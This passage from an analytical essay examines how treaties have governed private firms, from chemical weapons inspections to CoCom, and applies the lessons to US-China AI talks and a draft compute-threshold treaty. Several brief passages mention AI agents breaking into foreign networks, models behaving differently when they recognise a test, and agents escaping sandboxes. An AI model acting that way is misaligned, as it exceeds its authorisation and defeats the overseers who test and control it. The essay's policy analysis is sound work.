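A similar clause in an AI treaty would make the United States responsible for OpenAI's training runs, whether or not officials had known about them. A government with several leading developers would probably resist that. Accepting this responsibility was easier in 1967 because hardly any companies operated in space. The drafters would also have to specify which state is the "appropriate" one to supervise a company, which the Outer Space Treaty leaves open. If an American company trained a model in Malaysia, each government could say that the other should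 have supervised it.

### The League of Nations and the arms makers

Governments tried to control private arms makers by treaty long before AI. After the First World War, many people blamed the makers for encouraging the arms race and profiting from it. The Covenant of the League of Nations called private manufacture of munitions "open to grave objections" and required the Council to advise how to prevent its "evil effects".

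The first attempts were conventions on the arms trade, signed in 1919 and 1925, but neither came into general operation. The United States refused to ratify the first, partly because it did not expect Congress to pass the controls on private arms makers that the convention required. Other exporters would not accept limits that left American companies free. At the 1925 conference, countries without arms factories objected that publishing trade figures would reveal all the arms they bought, while countries with factories could arm themselves secretly.

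The League then turned to arms manufacture. Its Disarmament Conference opened in 1932, and in 1934 the United States, which had changed its position, proposed that governments license their arms makers, publish what those companies made and allow international inspection. Britain and other countries refused the inspections. By then Germany had left the League and was rearming, and the talks ended without an agreement. National law achieved more. In 1935 Congress required American arms makers and exporters to register with the government.

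The League's members could have licensed their own companies, which was the right legal route. The League failed because the main producing states did not agree to do this together, or to let outsiders check. The complaint from countries without factories could easily come up again over AI. A rule that made states report imports of AI chips, but not the chips they made or the models they trained, would expose Malaysia far more than the United States or China.

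### How the chemical industry came to accept inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best example of a treaty that regulates private companies through their governments. It opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, and it bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Many ingredients of these weapons also have civilian uses, so inspectors needed access to private factories as well as military depots. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and dyes but is one chemical step away from mustard gas.

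The negotiators therefore involved the industry before they had a final text. In September 1989 the Australian government held a conference in Canberra for officials and chemical companies from more than sixty countries. Industry representatives declared support for a ban and offered to help work out how to verify it. Trade associations from the United States, Western Europe, Japan and Australia continued to advise the negotiators in Geneva.

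Several governments also held trial inspections at working plants. The United States held its trial in 1989 at a West Virginia factory owned by Akzo, a Dutch company. The trials let officials test what inspectors needed to see, such as production records, pipework and samples, and what trade secrets they might learn in the process. British trials at military sites helped to develop "managed access", under which the host may cover sensitive equipment or remove papers but must find another way to address the inspectors' concern. The treaty has a separate annex on protecting confidential information.

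The chemical associations supported the treaty for several reasons. In the 1980s Iraq had used poison gas, made with ingredients and equipment from Western companies, against Iran and its own Kurdish population, and the scandal hurt the whole industry. Weapons were a negligible part of the industry's business, so a ban would cost it little in sales. The companies also expected tighter regulation of some kind and preferred rules that applied equally to their foreign competitors.

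Trade gave them a further reason, because the treaty gradually cut off sales of certain chemicals to countries that stayed outside. In 1997, when the US Senate was debating ratification, the Chemical Manufacturers Association warned that staying out could cost American companies up to $600 million a year in lost sales. The figure came from a lobby and may have been high, but senators who supported the treaty could use it to argue that American business would suffer if the Senate rejected it.

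### What happens at a 12-tonne plant

The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons such as sarin and substances with almost no other use. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some civilian uses, and Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in large quantities, such as phosgene. The limits for thiodiglycol, which is in part B of Schedule 2, are:

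- over 1 tonne a year, the state must declare the plant; and
- over 10 tonnes a year, the plant is open to routine inspection.

Suppose a factory makes 12 tonnes a year. The company reports this to its national authority, the office that every member state must set up to deal with the treaty. Within 90 days after the end of the year, the national authority declares it to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections from The Hague. The national authority also sends a forecast at least 60 days before each year begins.

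Because 12 tonnes is above the 10-tonne threshold for inspection, the OPCW may send inspectors. It must give the state at least 48 hours' notice before they reach the plant. They may stay for up to 96 hours and visit at most twice a year. National officials escort the inspectors, who compare the company's records with the declaration, look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals and check that nobody has diverted the thiodiglycol. If the records showed 12 tonnes made but only 9 sold or in storage, the inspectors would want to know where the other 3 went.

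Cutting production does not end the inspections at once, because the limits apply to the highest annual output of the previous three years as well as to the forecast. If the factory made 12 tonnes in 2024 and 8 tonnes a year after that, inspectors could still visit in 2027 but not in 2028, although the state would still have to declare the factory. The limits also apply to each plant separately, so ten plants making 9 tonnes each would produce 90 tonnes a year without a routine inspection.

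In the years before the Covid-19 pandemic, the OPCW carried out about 240 routine industrial inspections a year, although several thousand plants were open to inspection. Any member that seriously suspects another can request a challenge inspection anywhere in that member's territory. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the accused state cannot refuse the inspection and that only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop it. No member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first quarter-century.

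A national law can weaken the treaty it implements. The American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. Officials must get a warrant if a company does not consent to an inspection. Warrants are an ordinary protection in American law, but the president's power to refuse is hard to reconcile with a treaty that allows no refusal.

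The system also depends on states willing to enforce it. Syria joined in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons. The OPCW suspended its rights in 2021, but Russia protected it in the UN Security Council, as Wasil and colleagues recount. Factory inspections can catch a company that is breaking its government's rules, or a government that is hiding something in a factory, but they do much less to stop a government that ignores the findings.

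### Why the biological protocol collapsed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans another whole class of weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union violated it through its Biopreparat programme, which employed more than 50,000 people and produced anthrax and smallpox for use as weapons. The programme stayed secret until two of its scientists defected, in 1989 and 1992.

From 1995, negotiators worked on a protocol that would have required states to declare certain laboratories and factories and to accept visits to them. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the negotiations ended without an agreement.

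Wasil and colleagues attribute the American decision to concerns about proprietary information in one passage and to doubts that the measures would catch violators in another. The American ambassador, Donald Mahley, gave both reasons. He argued that a country could hide a serious weapons effort in places it did not have to declare, and that visits would put confidential business information and American biodefence work at risk. He also thought the protocol would weaken export controls.

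Drug companies had opposed routine visits for years, though they would accept investigations of specific suspicions if there were enough safeguards. They reasonably worried that a visitor who took a sample of a production microbe might be able to grow it, which would be a much greater loss than a competitor learning a reactor's temperature.

Still, industry's objections were probably not decisive. Chemical companies had also worried about their secrets, and negotiators had found ways to protect those secrets. Intrusive inspections under the biological protocol would have achieved less. Ordinary equipment can produce a dangerous quantity of a pathogen from a tiny sample, so no equivalent of the 10-tonne limit would separate harmless sites from suspicious ones.

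The US government also had its own laboratories to protect. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that American agencies had secretly tested a model germ bomb and built a small germ factory from commercial equipment. Officials said the research was defensive. The Bush administration also distrusted arms control in general, and that December it announced that the US would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It would have had reasons to reject the protocol even if the drug companies had supported it. But their support might have made rejection harder, as the chemical industry's support had done four years earlier.

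### What an AI treaty would ask of companies

AI developers now test whether their models could help someone make a chemical weapon. Sofi (2026) points out in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* that the OPCW cannot require a company in San Francisco to submit these evaluations for review, or to consult it before releasing a model. The organisation published a report in March 2026 on how AI affects the Chemical Weapons Convention, and wants developers to work with it. Anthropic has advertised for a specialist in chemical weapons and explosives, and OpenAI has reportedly advertised a similar post, but whoever they hire will answer to the company.

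The OPCW cannot itself compel a chemical company. Its inspectors can enter a factory because the state has promised access and passed a law to provide it. No state has made a corresponding promise for AI. The chemical treaty requires governments to forbid their people from helping anyone make chemical weapons. That might cover an AI developer that knowingly helped, but the treaty does not require anyone to test a model. Sofi found in April 2026 that laws in California and the European Union required leading developers to publish their risk frameworks, but that none of the laws specifically covered weapons evaluations. He proposes requiring developers to disclose these evaluations to an outside body with the expertise to judge them. States could add this duty without inventing a new kind of treaty, but the results would need protection because they might show an attacker which questions work.

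Existing and proposed AI treaties follow the same pattern. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, is for states and the European Union. It lets each party decide how to apply its principles to private companies, and it does not cover national defence.

The draft by Scher and colleagues is much stricter and shows what verification might require. It is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. Only states would be parties, and the United States and China would lead. Each state would promise to prohibit and prevent such development within its jurisdiction. It would also have to report its companies' large training runs to a new technical body.

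The draft measures a training run by the number of calculations it takes. Like the chemical treaty, it sets two limits, but it bans any run above the upper one.

| | Plant making thiodiglycol | Company training a model under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | over 1 tonne a year | over 10²² calculations |
| Inspection | over 10 tonnes a year | over 10²² calculations |
| Ban | none if the purpose is peaceful | over 10²⁴ calculations |
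| When the state reports | after the year ends, with a forecast before it begins | before training begins |
| Inspectors' presence | up to 96 hours, at most twice a year | on site to approve the run before it begins |

A second rule deals with chips. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a declared building that inspectors can visit. The two rules fit together. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision calculations a second, so 16 of them running at half their maximum speed would do

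16 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ a second.

At that rate, someone with an undeclared group of chips could break the reporting rule, set at 10²² calculations, in about a week, but would need about two years to break the ban, set at 10²⁴. Under the American rule of November 2026, a Chinese company could still rent computing abroad equal to roughly 800 H100s, which would reach the ban's limit in about 15 days. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, four times the limit.

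A developer would face the most intrusive checks before a training run between the two limits. Its government would have to give the technical body supervised, logged access to all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. They could not take storage devices away, but the state would have to provide copies of the model on request, including the finished one. Verification would also include interviews with researchers, because the draft restricts research that could lead to superintelligence.

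Companies that own chips would also have duties. States would send the technical body a register of every large group of chips, with locations and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and the body's approval. Broken chips would still count until inspectors confirmed their destruction. The draft allows data centres to remain privately owned. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could take over chips through eminent domain, which lets it seize property for public use if it pays compensation.

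Taiwan would need a separate arrangement, because few governments recognise it as a state and Beijing would object to its signature. The draft proposes one modelled on nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar agreement could put inspectors in TSMC's factories without settling whether Taiwan can make treaties.

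### How far the chemical comparison holds

The comparison works best for data centres. Like a chemical factory, a large data centre is expensive, hard to hide and dependent on specialised suppliers. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect that those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find, so their own limit of 16 looks optimistic. There are far fewer large AI sites than chemical plants, so inspectors could visit every large AI site instead of a sample.

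Private companies have also put up with foreign inspectors for longer than 96 hours. Under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet and later Russian inspectors kept a continuous watch outside a Hercules factory in Magna, Utah, from 1988 to 2001. Hercules made rocket motors for the US government, so it could not easily object. The New START treaty did not include continuous monitoring at missile factories, and Wasil and colleagues suggest that cost may have been one reason.

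Software is more like biology, because anyone who gets a copy of a model's weights can make more, as with a production microbe. An inspector who reads a company's training code may learn methods that took years to develop, and covering a screen would not help if the code is what needs checking. Developers that keep their weights private would have good reason to resist a rule that could send finished models to an international body. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information. Counting chips and recording how much they were running would avoid most of this problem, but would reveal less about what a company was training.

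Limits on AI would also go out of date much faster than limits on chemicals. Ten tonnes of thiodiglycol makes as much mustard gas today as it did in 1997. For AI, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. If that continued, in a little over four years a training run of 10²² calculations would produce a model as capable as one trained today with 10²⁴, the level at which the ban applies. Companies need not report runs below 10²².

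To address this, the draft restricts research and lets the head of the technical body change the limits immediately, for up to 30 days. The chemical treaty's limits have never had to change that fast. Its members first changed the schedules in 2019, when they added the Novichok family of nerve agents, more than a year and a half after someone used one in the English city of Salisbury. A company planning a multiyear investment would find limits that can change overnight much harder to accept than the chemical industry's fixed ones.

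The biggest difference is what the companies would give up. The chemical treaty left almost everything that chemical companies sold on the market. A ban on large training runs would stop OpenAI and Anthropic from building their next main product, so they seem unlikely to help write the rules as willingly as the chemical associations did. Their governments would also give up something they want, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their chemical weapons. The chemical precedent therefore supports Sofi's proposal on disclosing weapons evaluations, which would leave the companies' main business alone, better than it supports a halt.

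Trade penalties could change AI companies' incentives, as they did for chemical companies. The draft would deny AI chips to countries that didn't join, so developers there would have trouble growing. But when American chemical companies lobbied the Senate in 1997, more than seventy countries had already ratified the chemical weapons treaty, including many of their customers. An AI agreement that began with the United States and China would start without such a group of customers, and the two governments would have to impose the limits on their own developers first.

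## Whether Washington and Beijing can commit their AI companies

If the United States and China agreed to limit their AI developers, each government would need enough support at home to keep its promise. *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*, a 1988 article by the political scientist Robert Putnam, gives the standard account of this problem. It compares international negotiation to a game on two boards, in which the negotiator bargains with foreign governments on one and with people at home on the other. A move that works with foreign governments may fail at home.

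### The two-level game

Putnam used the term "win-set" for all the deals that people in a negotiator's home country would accept. Two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap. Acceptance at home may mean a vote in the Senate, but Putnam also counted any informal decision needed to carry out the deal. By that definition, an AI developer has something close to a vote if the government needs its engineers to make the deal work.

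A government may break a promise because it wants to, or because it cannot get the promise accepted at home. Putnam called the second kind of breach "involuntary defection". Woodrow Wilson, for example, helped to write the Treaty of Versailles, but the Senate refused to ratify it. Foreign governments often cannot tell which kind has occurred, because a government that never meant to comply can blame its legislature or its companies.

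Suppose Washington and Beijing are bargaining over how many days a developer must hold back a finished model while outsiders test it. Beijing insists on at least 30 days, because a shorter test would not justify opening its own companies to outsiders. American officials want the shortest possible test but would accept up to 60 days. Now suppose a leading American developer sets its own limit, and officials cannot run the test without the developer's help.

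| Longest test the developer accepts | Deals open to the two governments |
|---|---|
| 60 days or more | 30 to 60 days |
| 35 days | 30 to 35 days |
| 20 days | none |

A developer's limit of 35 days helps the American negotiators, because they can truthfully tell Beijing that they cannot go higher, and they end up close to the short test they wanted. No deal is possible if the limit is 20 days. Washington could then try to force the developer to accept a longer test, or offer it a government contract or protection from lawsuits in return for its consent. If the offer raised the developer's limit from 20 days to 40, any test between 30 and 40 days would become possible.

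The problem grows with the number of developers. If a deal needs six companies and each has a 90% chance of complying, independently of the others, the chance that all six comply is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Because real companies watch each other, it is probably more likely that all six comply, but one breach could also quickly lead the others to stop complying.

### From New York to Shenzhen

The current talks between the two governments grew out of trade negotiations. On 20 September 2026 the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. They discussed trade and then AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first AI dialogue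 under their trade consultation mechanism. Officials from the two countries had already met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president.

Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week, and the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. According to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. The Chinese government's English text, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one, uses "AI" throughout. The difference may only reflect taste, but the two sides will need a shared term if they ever have to define which models a rule covers.

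On 10 November Bessent said he wanted to use the next round to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China did not mention either subject in its public summary of the dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

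Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of it from the same interview. One is that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and the other is that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first is much stricter, because it would apply to a drone choosing a target, while a general could satisfy the second by approving the whole campaign at the start.

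No written statement released after the talks included the understanding, according to the American broadcaster VOA. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Xi said the countries should ensure AI "remains under human control". But China's foreign ministry did not mention limits on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech site Centrum.cz. Trump said that he and Xi favoured safeguards "at least on a minimal basis" and had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

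The two governments have written down positions on military AI before. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its published account of the meeting. China also signed a joint statement with the Netherlands in 2026 supporting international governance of military AI and a role for the United Nations, the Egyptian site Elbalad reported. That statement is fairly general, but it suggests Beijing does not object to putting its views on military AI in writing.

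The Shenzhen understanding requires little of companies, because each government can carry it out by giving orders to its own armed forces. Companies would have to do much more under the dialogue on testing. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two sides had confirmed the next round for 27 November and would again prepare for it through the trade mechanism. It is unclear whether that meeting took place, as neither government appears to have published an account of it by early December. There is no public sign that any company attended either round, and reports of the September talks name only officials.

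One advantage of running the talks through trade officials is that they can offer concessions on tariffs or minerals in return for concessions on AI. This may make a deal acceptable to people who would reject an agreement on AI alone. On 24 November, days after the United States tightened its chip rules, Beijing extended its pause on export restrictions for gallium and other minerals sold to American buyers, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

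A trade quarrel can stop the AI talks, and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, as Sky News Arabia reported, citing the Financial Times. Bessent is also an awkward person to lead the dialogue, because he is asking Beijing to restrain its developers while his department punishes some of them. The department helped to write the November chip rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. It has also imposed sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets, and China's commerce ministry says the allegations have no factual basis, as Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* reported.

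### Who would raise the alarm

The incident channel depends even more on companies. Suppose an American developer's AI agent breaks into a Chinese electricity company's network during a test. The developer has to notice the break-in and tell the US government. An American official has to decide that the incident is serious enough to report, and someone in Beijing has to receive the message and believe it. If the developer says nothing, no one will use the channel until the Chinese discover the break-in themselves.

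Such an incident is quite plausible, since OpenAI's agents have already broken into government websites in the United States and Australia. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks it is unclear how either government would assure the other that a similar break-in was not a deliberate attack. Stephen Wu, a fund manager quoted in the same article, asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. Neither government has answered these questions publicly, and EconoTimes notes that neither has said what a government should do after receiving an alert.

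It might help to require developers to report any unauthorised access to a foreign system within, say, 24 hours of discovering it, whether or not they thought it serious. Companies have an interest in playing down their own accidents, and this rule would stop them from deciding which ones are serious enough to report. It would also produce many false alarms.

Even a well-designed channel is of little use if nobody answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on incidents at sea relied on lower-level contact, with ships signalling their intentions directly to each other and the two navies meeting every year to review incidents. The equivalent for AI would put technical staff from American and Chinese developers in contact,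 with officials listening. Both governments would probably worry about what those staff might reveal.

### What Washington can make its developers do

In July 2026 CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the Trump administration was deciding who could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had chosen the users of Mythos, its cybersecurity model, through Project Glasswing, and that OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. Both companies now needed government approval for their partner lists. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

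An earlier intervention was blunter. In June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to treat its latest models as export-controlled, and Anthropic withdrew them from public release, according to Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. They found the letter so vague that they could not tell whether it covered the models themselves, their use, or both. (A note in the article says that Claude, Anthropic's own model, largely wrote the section containing this account, with the authors editing. The section cites Bloomberg's report on the letter.)

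If these accounts are right, Washington can get a model off the market without passing a law, and faster than a treaty could. But both measures apply only to finished models, and Anthropic could keep training the next one. No federal statute appears to require a licence for a training run, so a promise to Beijing about training would need new legislation or the companies' consent.

The June letter also shows how much officials rely on companies for information. According to Dodge and Hochberg, it was "supposedly" a response to Amazon researchers who had shown that users could get around the models' safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's main suppliers of computing power, so the government may have learned of a danger in one company's product from another company with a commercial interest in it.

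The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested whether the US government could make a developer accept its terms. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 officials gave Anthropic a deadline to agree and threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private production. Anthropic refused, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

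The government then tried to exclude Anthropic by declaring it a supply chain risk, a decision that the courts have upheld only in part. So far, Anthropic has lost government business, but the Pentagon has not got the terms it wanted. The government could also exclude a developer that trained a forbidden model. This would hurt a developer that depended on government contracts much more than one whose customers were nearly all private. The appeals court's ruling for the government concerned the reliability of a military supplier, and it is not obvious that breaking a promise made to China would count as unreliability.

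In the spring the Pentagon would not accept a supplier's ban on fully autonomous weapons, and in November the president apparently agreed with Xi that humans should always be involved in military decisions. The two positions are compatible if the Pentagon objected mainly to a company setting the limit. If so, Beijing would do better to seek limits on military use from the US government than to rely on conditions in a developer's contract.

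Trump may be a bigger obstacle than the developers. VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. But he also said after Shenzhen that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint. Some members of Congress want far more regulation, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative who has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

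The administration's departments disagree as well. Bessent has publicly criticised the Commerce Department for leaving a company suspected of chip smuggling off its trade blacklist. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, told The Straits Times that Beijing recognises that American agencies have "different practices" and is being patient while Washington decides what it wants. A Chinese negotiator estimating the American win-set would have to follow these arguments and the companies' lobbying.

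### What Beijing can make its developers do

China has more formal control over the release of models. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs the system, which in practice works much like a licence. But organisations do not need this approval to develop or use such AI if they do not offer it to the public in mainland China. The assessments also include close checks of political content, which reveal little about whether a model can hack a power grid.

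The Communist Party can also influence companies in other ways. Chinese law requires companies to provide the conditions for party organisations to operate inside them. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, also develops AI models. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of its main Beijing subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. An official on the board may hear of a project early, and executives know the state can take harsher measures if they ignore advice.

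One of those measures is to stop people leaving the country. Manus, an AI start-up founded in China, moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta that December. Beijing reviewed the sale and barred two of the founders from leaving China, the Financial Times reported in March 2026. On 30 November the US government warned companies that new Chinese regulations might restrict some managers and employees from entering or leaving the country, according to Sky News Arabia. China's commerce ministry replied that law-abiding companies had nothing to worry about.

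The Manus case also shows the limits of this control. The founders had moved their company abroad and found an American buyer before Beijing stepped in. The ride-hailing company Didi also acted before Beijing stopped it, listing its shares in New York in 2021 although the internet regulator had reportedly urged it to wait. Within days the regulator ordered Didi's app out of Chinese app stores, and in 2022 it fined the company about $1.2 billion. The punishment was severe, but Beijing had not prevented the listing. Acting only after the fact would be a serious weakness in an AI agreement if a single training run could do the damage.

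Chinese developers have also put performance ahead of official wishes. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train on Huawei's chips, but that it went back to Nvidia's after running into technical problems. But DeepSeek is now reportedly training its next flagship models on Huawei chips, and Alibaba says it is using its own chips for its next model, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. American restrictions probably drove much of this shift by making Nvidia's chips harder to get.

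Beijing has also proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained with sensitive data. Publishing a model's weights makes them available abroad, so if the controls covered publication, Chinese officials could stop an open-weight release before copies spread. It is unclear how strictly they would apply the rule to companies whose open models have won China users around the world.

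Beijing can probably commit its developers more reliably than Washington can, because it needs less domestic agreement to write a rule and a Chinese court is very unlikely to strike one down. Its main difficulty is persuading outsiders that its developers are bound. If an American company objected to a secret order, it could sue and journalists could report the case, but a similar dispute in China might never become public.

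### The case against arms control for AI

Dodge and Hochberg think Beijing would use this secrecy to cheat. They argue that American courts would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. They also think China favours arms control because it is behind and slowing everyone else would help it catch up. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance as precedents. They propose that the United States instead deny China advanced chips, cloud computing and talent, and develop AI as fast as possible.

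The Soviet germ weapons programme supports their worry, as does the difference between the two legal systems, which would make secret cheating harder in the United States. But the argument is about Beijing's intentions. If the party controls companies tightly enough to organise cheating, it can also make them comply. Which it does will depend on what it expects to gain and on the risk of getting caught, which inspection can raise. Under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed more than 1,800 missiles while American inspectors watched, although Washington later accused Russia of building a forbidden missile and left the treaty in 2019.

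Dodge and Hochberg's claim that China wants limits because it is behind is only partly convincing. A limit that both sides kept could preserve the American lead, so the argument also has to assume that China would secretly break the limit. That worry is reasonable, but it makes their case depend heavily on verification.

The article argues that verification is impossible because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign, leaving inspectors nothing to count. That is a strong argument against verifying how people use a model, but a weaker one against counting chips. The article's own policy of denying chips to China requires the US government to know where the chips are. The article admits that some chips get past current controls, and Gulf News reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress on 3 December that he believed smugglers were moving computers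 containing his company's chips. Denial would also depend on companies such as Nvidia, so the government would still have to get them to cooperate.

James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, is more moderate. Asked at a Brookings Institution event in October whether arms control was the right framework for AI at this stage, he said, "The short answer is no," according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He pointed out that the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need, and he suggested standards, principles and guidelines instead. Missile negotiators could count silos from satellite photographs, but companies hold much of the corresponding information about AI, such as what a model can do and how its developer trained it. Lewis's objection would be somewhat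 weaker if governments made developers report this information.

### Starting with incidents and tests

Kyle Chan of Brookings agrees that an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. At the October event he proposed "selective sharing", in which the two governments would begin by exchanging limited information about worrying incidents, including some already public, and add more over time. He thought it important for the talks to be official, because Chinese participants need approval from the top before they can engage.

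Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, argued for exchanging technical knowledge without requiring either side to accept binding limits. He suggested working on how to test for loss of control, and on what to do about models that behave differently when they recognise a test. He also asked how developers could build sandboxes (closed environments for testing models) that models can't escape. Both governments have reason to care about this, since an agent that escapes from a Chinese sandbox could end up on an American network.

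Domestic support for this approach would be much easier to win. In the earlier example, a developer that refused to delay a release by more than 20 days might still agree to explain how it tests a model. The approach would also partly answer the objection that China would cheat, because neither side would give up a capability in return for the other's promise. The main danger is that a detailed account of how an agent escaped a sandbox, which could help someone build a better one, could also help someone else get an agent out. Officials would need technical advice to decide what was safe to share.

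Much of that advice would have to come from developers, because their staff build the sandboxes and run many of the tests, so trade officials could hardly conduct the exchange alone. The governments could bring in company experts as advisers, as the chemical weapons negotiators did with trade associations, and still make the decisions themselves. American companies might be reluctant to describe their methods to Chinese competitors, so the first exchanges might have to go through government testing bodies.

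The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin, argued that the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before releasing a system. That would go further than Chan and Sheehan's proposals because it would put a duty on companies, which each government would have to write into its own rules. Washington would then find out how many of its developers accepted the duty. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

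## Clubs of supplier countries

A supplier club is an informal group of exporting countries that settle on a common list of sensitive goods. Each member then licenses its own companies' exports under its own law. The club doesn't need the buyer's agreement, whereas talks between Washington and Beijing can fail if either side refuses.

Suppose a buyer whom the members distrust orders a listed machine from a French manufacturer. The manufacturer applies for an export licence, and the French government refuses and tells the other members. If the buyer then tries a German manufacturer, the German government should refuse too, or at least consult the French government before approving the sale. A club depends on this rule against undercutting, because without it a government that refuses a licence loses its own manufacturer the order and a foreign competitor gets it. The manufacturers make no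 commitments to the club, but each risks prosecution at home if it exports without a licence.

### CoCom's lists and exceptions

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, began work in Paris in January 1950. It tried to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet Union and other communist countries. In its last years it had 17 members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia.

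CoCom was not based on a treaty. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, calls it a "gentlemen's agreement" and puts its staff at about a dozen and its budget at roughly $500,000 a year. Its members kept three lists, for nuclear goods, munitions and dual-use goods. The lists were secret, partly to deny information to the Soviets and partly to avoid political opposition at home.

A government that wanted to let a company sell a listed item to Moscow had to ask for an exception, and every other member had to agree. Members had 18 days to answer, with a possible two-week extension. But governments could decide alone on the less sensitive items, which made up roughly half of the dual-use list.

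CoCom's unanimity rule let each member veto the others' sales, but only those that a government chose to submit to the committee. In 1976 an American company, Cyril Bath, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government refused at first because the Soviet aircraft industry could use them. After learning that such presses were available from France, it asked CoCom for an exception. French companies had been exporting the presses without CoCom's approval, but France had never admitted this, so the committee rejected the American request. Cyril Bath, which had followed the rules, lost the order, and the Soviet Union still got its presses.

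The members also disagreed about what belonged on the lists. Of the 214 categories of goods on the American control list in the late 1980s, only 124 matched CoCom's. Western Europe traded much more with the Soviet bloc than the United States did, so it lost more from strict controls. Some allies suspected Washington of delaying their requests in order to help American companies, and in 1982 they quarreled with Washington over equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. By then, President Reagan had persuaded the members to hold CoCom's first ministerial meeting in 25 years, according to the National Academies, and they began a full review of the dual-use list.

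### How the Soviet navy got its milling machines

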